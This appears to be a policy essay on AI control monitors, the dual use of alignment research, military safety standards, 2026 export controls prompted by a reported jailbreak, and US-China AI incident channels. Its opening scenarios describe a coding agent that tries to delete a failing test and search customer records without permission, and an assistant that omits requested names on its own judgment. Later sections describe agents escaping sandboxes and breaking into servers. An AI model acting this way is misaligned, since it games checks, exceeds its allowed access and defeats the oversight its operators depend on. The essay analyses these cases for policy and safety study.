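A software company tells its coding agent to fix a fault in the payment system without opening customer records. The agent can't get a test to pass, so it tries to delete the test and then to search the customer database for clues. Both steps score above 70, and an engineer rejects them. The company gets safer software and its customers keep their privacy, but managers can also use the log to see which engineers needed the most help.

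An intelligence agency gives its analysts an assistant with the same monitor. One analyst asks for a list of everyone who met a foreign opposition leader last year. When the assistant starts adding people just because their names are similar, the monitor stops it, which keeps innocent people off the list. The assistant then leaves out four people who appear to be journalists, because it was trained to be careful about the press. The request was for "everyone", so the monitor scores the omission 85, and the analyst tells the assistant to put the journalists back.

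An army installs the monitor on a system that ranks vehicles for attack within a marked area. The system proposes a truck two kilometres outside the area, and the monitor stops it. The system then moves another truck to the bottom of the list because the people around it seem to be queuing for food. If the instructions include the rules on protecting civilians, the monitor gives this step a low score and would give an attack on the truck a high one. If the instructions mention only vehicle types and locations, the monitor treats the lower ranking as a fault.

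The monitor catches real errors in all three places, but it also flags a model for being more scrupulous than its owner. It enforces whatever instructions it is given, so its effect depends largely on who writes them and who can change the threshold. If the targeting system proposes 300 vehicles a day and the monitor stops one in ten, an officer who spends two minutes reviewing each one it stops needs an hour a day. Raising the threshold until the monitor stops one in 100 cuts this to six minutes. A software company can usually spare the hour, but a commander under fire will be tempted to raise the threshold.

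### Is alignment research itself dual use?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that the problem will grow with more capable AI. They consider a future system that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. If its goals differ from its makers' goals, it might take power for itself. If it does what its makers want, they might use it to take power. Their argument that alignment research can increase this second danger goes roughly like this:

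1. Nobody can carry out an elaborate plan with an AI system that behaves unpredictably.
2. Alignment methods make systems predictable and useful.
3. Many of these methods work for whoever holds the model, including a thief or a government that coerces the developer.
4. Progress on alignment therefore probably makes catastrophic misuse easier.

They do not think the trade-off is inevitable. A very capable system with a firm goal of resisting misuse might succeed. But many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or redirect them. The wrong people could also redirect a corrigible system, but a system that nobody can redirect is dangerous if its makers got its goals wrong.

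Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness, because it makes a system's behaviour more stable without determining what that behaviour is. They see no equally direct path from robustness research to a misuse catastrophe. This is reasonable for a chatbot that refuses to help poisoners, but not for weapons, because an army that has chosen what a drone should attack needs the drone to behave stably when an enemy tries to deceive it.

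The evidence so far is more about manipulating information than using force. In 2025, changes to the hidden instructions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, apparently led it to promote claims of a white genocide in South Africa. Grok also praised Hitler after being instructed to be more "politically incorrect". This steering was crude enough to be widely noticed. Better methods would have let the company push its views with fewer embarrassing side effects, which supports Ball and Hackemann's claim that improvements in alignment also help manipulators.

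Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments can censor AI without alignment methods, for instance by banning foreign models, as China does. Steering goes further than a ban because it lets a government shape the answers of the models it allows. A better objection is that companies would develop steering anyway, since customers pay for models that follow instructions. An individual alignment researcher may therefore add little to the risk of misuse, but by the same reasoning also deserves less credit for making models safer.

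Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping alignment research because they think the research is necessary to prevent serious harm. They want a variety of competing models, and tests that can reveal what a model suppresses even if its developer does not help. Such tests would work on a public chatbot but not on an analyst's AI assistant on a classified network, because outsiders cannot query it.

### Does military demand weaken safety standards?

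Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that national security framing has made AI less safe. They contrast AI with nuclear power, for which American engineers worked out how to set limits on acceptable risk during the Cold War, despite a real arms race. Elected representatives and regulators had a say in those limits, and engineers then had to show that a reactor met them. With AI, they argue, companies and some safety organisations have used a supposed race with China to justify fast adoption before anyone has agreed on a limit.

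Khlaaf and Myers West object partly to how AI companies use the term "safety case". In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. AI companies use the term for looser arguments about a model's general capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general. A military official who sees the familiar term may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

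The difference in standards can be large. Safety engineers grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The last column below gives the number of realistic tests a system must pass without failure to show, with about 95 percent confidence, that it meets the limit.

| Safety integrity level | Highest allowed failure rate | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | About 30 |
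| 2 | 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Anthropic's nuclear classifier missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts in its final test, which would put it at the lowest level of this standard. The comparison is rough, since the classifier is one of several safeguards and nobody built it to meet the standard. But it shows how far a good result in AI can fall short of what engineers expect from the last safeguard in a dangerous plant.

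Khlaaf and Myers West's main military example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence. They say the task force tested capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and that it ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". DARPA's AI Forge also gives their argument some support, because it seeks ways to correct an agent without degrading its mission performance.

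But not all defence institutions are pushing to adopt AI quickly. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves cite the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. The commercial market has also done much to hurry AI into use without military pressure. National security framing probably makes weak standards easier to excuse, but it did not create them.

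The opposing view is that armed forces need dependable systems and will pay for safety work that ordinary customers neglect. DARPA makes this argument for AI Forge. The helicopter that withstood DARPA's hackers in 2015 supports it, since few civilian customers would have paid for that much proof. But in the 1980s, agencies asked for high-assurance A1 computers and then bought cheaper machines. Research grants show only that someone in a defence ministry wants dependable AI. Better evidence would be a contract that sets a maximum failure rate for a stated use, and a buyer that rejects a popular model for exceeding it.

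### Export controls on models

In June 2026 the US government held two commercial models to a stricter safety standard than their developer thought reasonable. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before it could export or transfer either model, or give access to any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

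The government was worried about a jailbreak. Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use the models' hacking skills. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

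Outsiders could not judge who was right because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted three days later, the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Commerce had often sent private letters of this kind to chip exporters, but those concerned particular customers, mostly in China, while the June letter covered every foreigner.

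On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. Four days later, after a review, Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Commerce also treated use of the models over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using cloud software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought Commerce lacked that power. An Anthropic customer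 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November formally removes the export classification that the Biden administration created for AI model weights in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The same rule adds restrictions on exports of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs Commerce's export controls, says the aim is to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round limits on chip shipments.

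### Could control tools be next?

The June letter covered models but not the tools that control them. However, Mayer Brown warns that Commerce could apply the same reasoning to other AI products sold through the cloud, especially those that find software flaws. A good monitor for coding agents might be one of these products, because it has to recognise the code an attacker would write. Arms-export rules already cover software designed specifically for a weapon, so they could apply to robustness training for a particular drone.

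Open-source tools are less exposed to US export rules, which generally exempt software that anyone can freely download. Most of what AI Forge's universities produce should therefore be exempt, as long as they publish it. Controls would mainly affect private tools, including some of the best monitors, and companies that employ foreign researchers. For two weeks in June, every foreign safety researcher at Anthropic needed a licence to access the company's most capable models.

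The episode also gave AI companies mixed incentives. If a model's export depends on how well its safeguards hold up, developers have a strong commercial reason to improve them. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products over a reported jailbreak has less reason to tell the government about jailbreaks of its own models. A published standard that gave companies time to fix a fault before restrictions began would reduce that problem. The Commerce Department could write one, and Mayer Brown suggests a category in the existing export rules that it could use.

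### Would rivals gain from each other's tools?

Although export controls are based on the idea that a rival's gain is a loss, the United States and China have also started to act as though each benefits from the other's control over AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. They also agreed to strengthen crisis communications between their armed forces, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

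ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage defines an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

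The channel gives each country a reason to want the other to have good monitors. Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that escapes its sandbox and starts breaking into American servers:

1. The company's monitor detects the escape.
2. The company tells its government, which warns Washington.
3. American officials can treat the break-in as a probable accident and get technical details that help to stop it.

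If the monitor misses the escape, Washington sees only a cyberattack from China. This kind of accident is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in the summer of 2026. China could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Detailed logs would make that lie harder to sustain, but a government might refuse to share them.

The United States would probably gain if Chinese developers had better sandboxes and better monitors to detect escaping agents, much as it would have gained from better locks on Soviet nuclear weapons. But robustness training would make Chinese drones harder to deceive, and steering methods would help Chinese censors.

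The two countries went further in November. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

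A promise to keep humans involved in targeting decisions could require very little, since an officer who approves 20 targets in five minutes is involved in all 20 decisions. Control tools could make the promise more demanding, for example by recording what the officer saw, how long each decision took and how often the officer rejected the system's advice. Each army could use these records to check its own officers. If they almost never reject the advice, they may not be reviewing it carefully.

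Checking the other side's systems would be much harder. Neither military is likely to let the other inspect its targeting software or logs, and a country could change its software after an inspection. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident would be easier, since the two governments could do that without exchanging any code.
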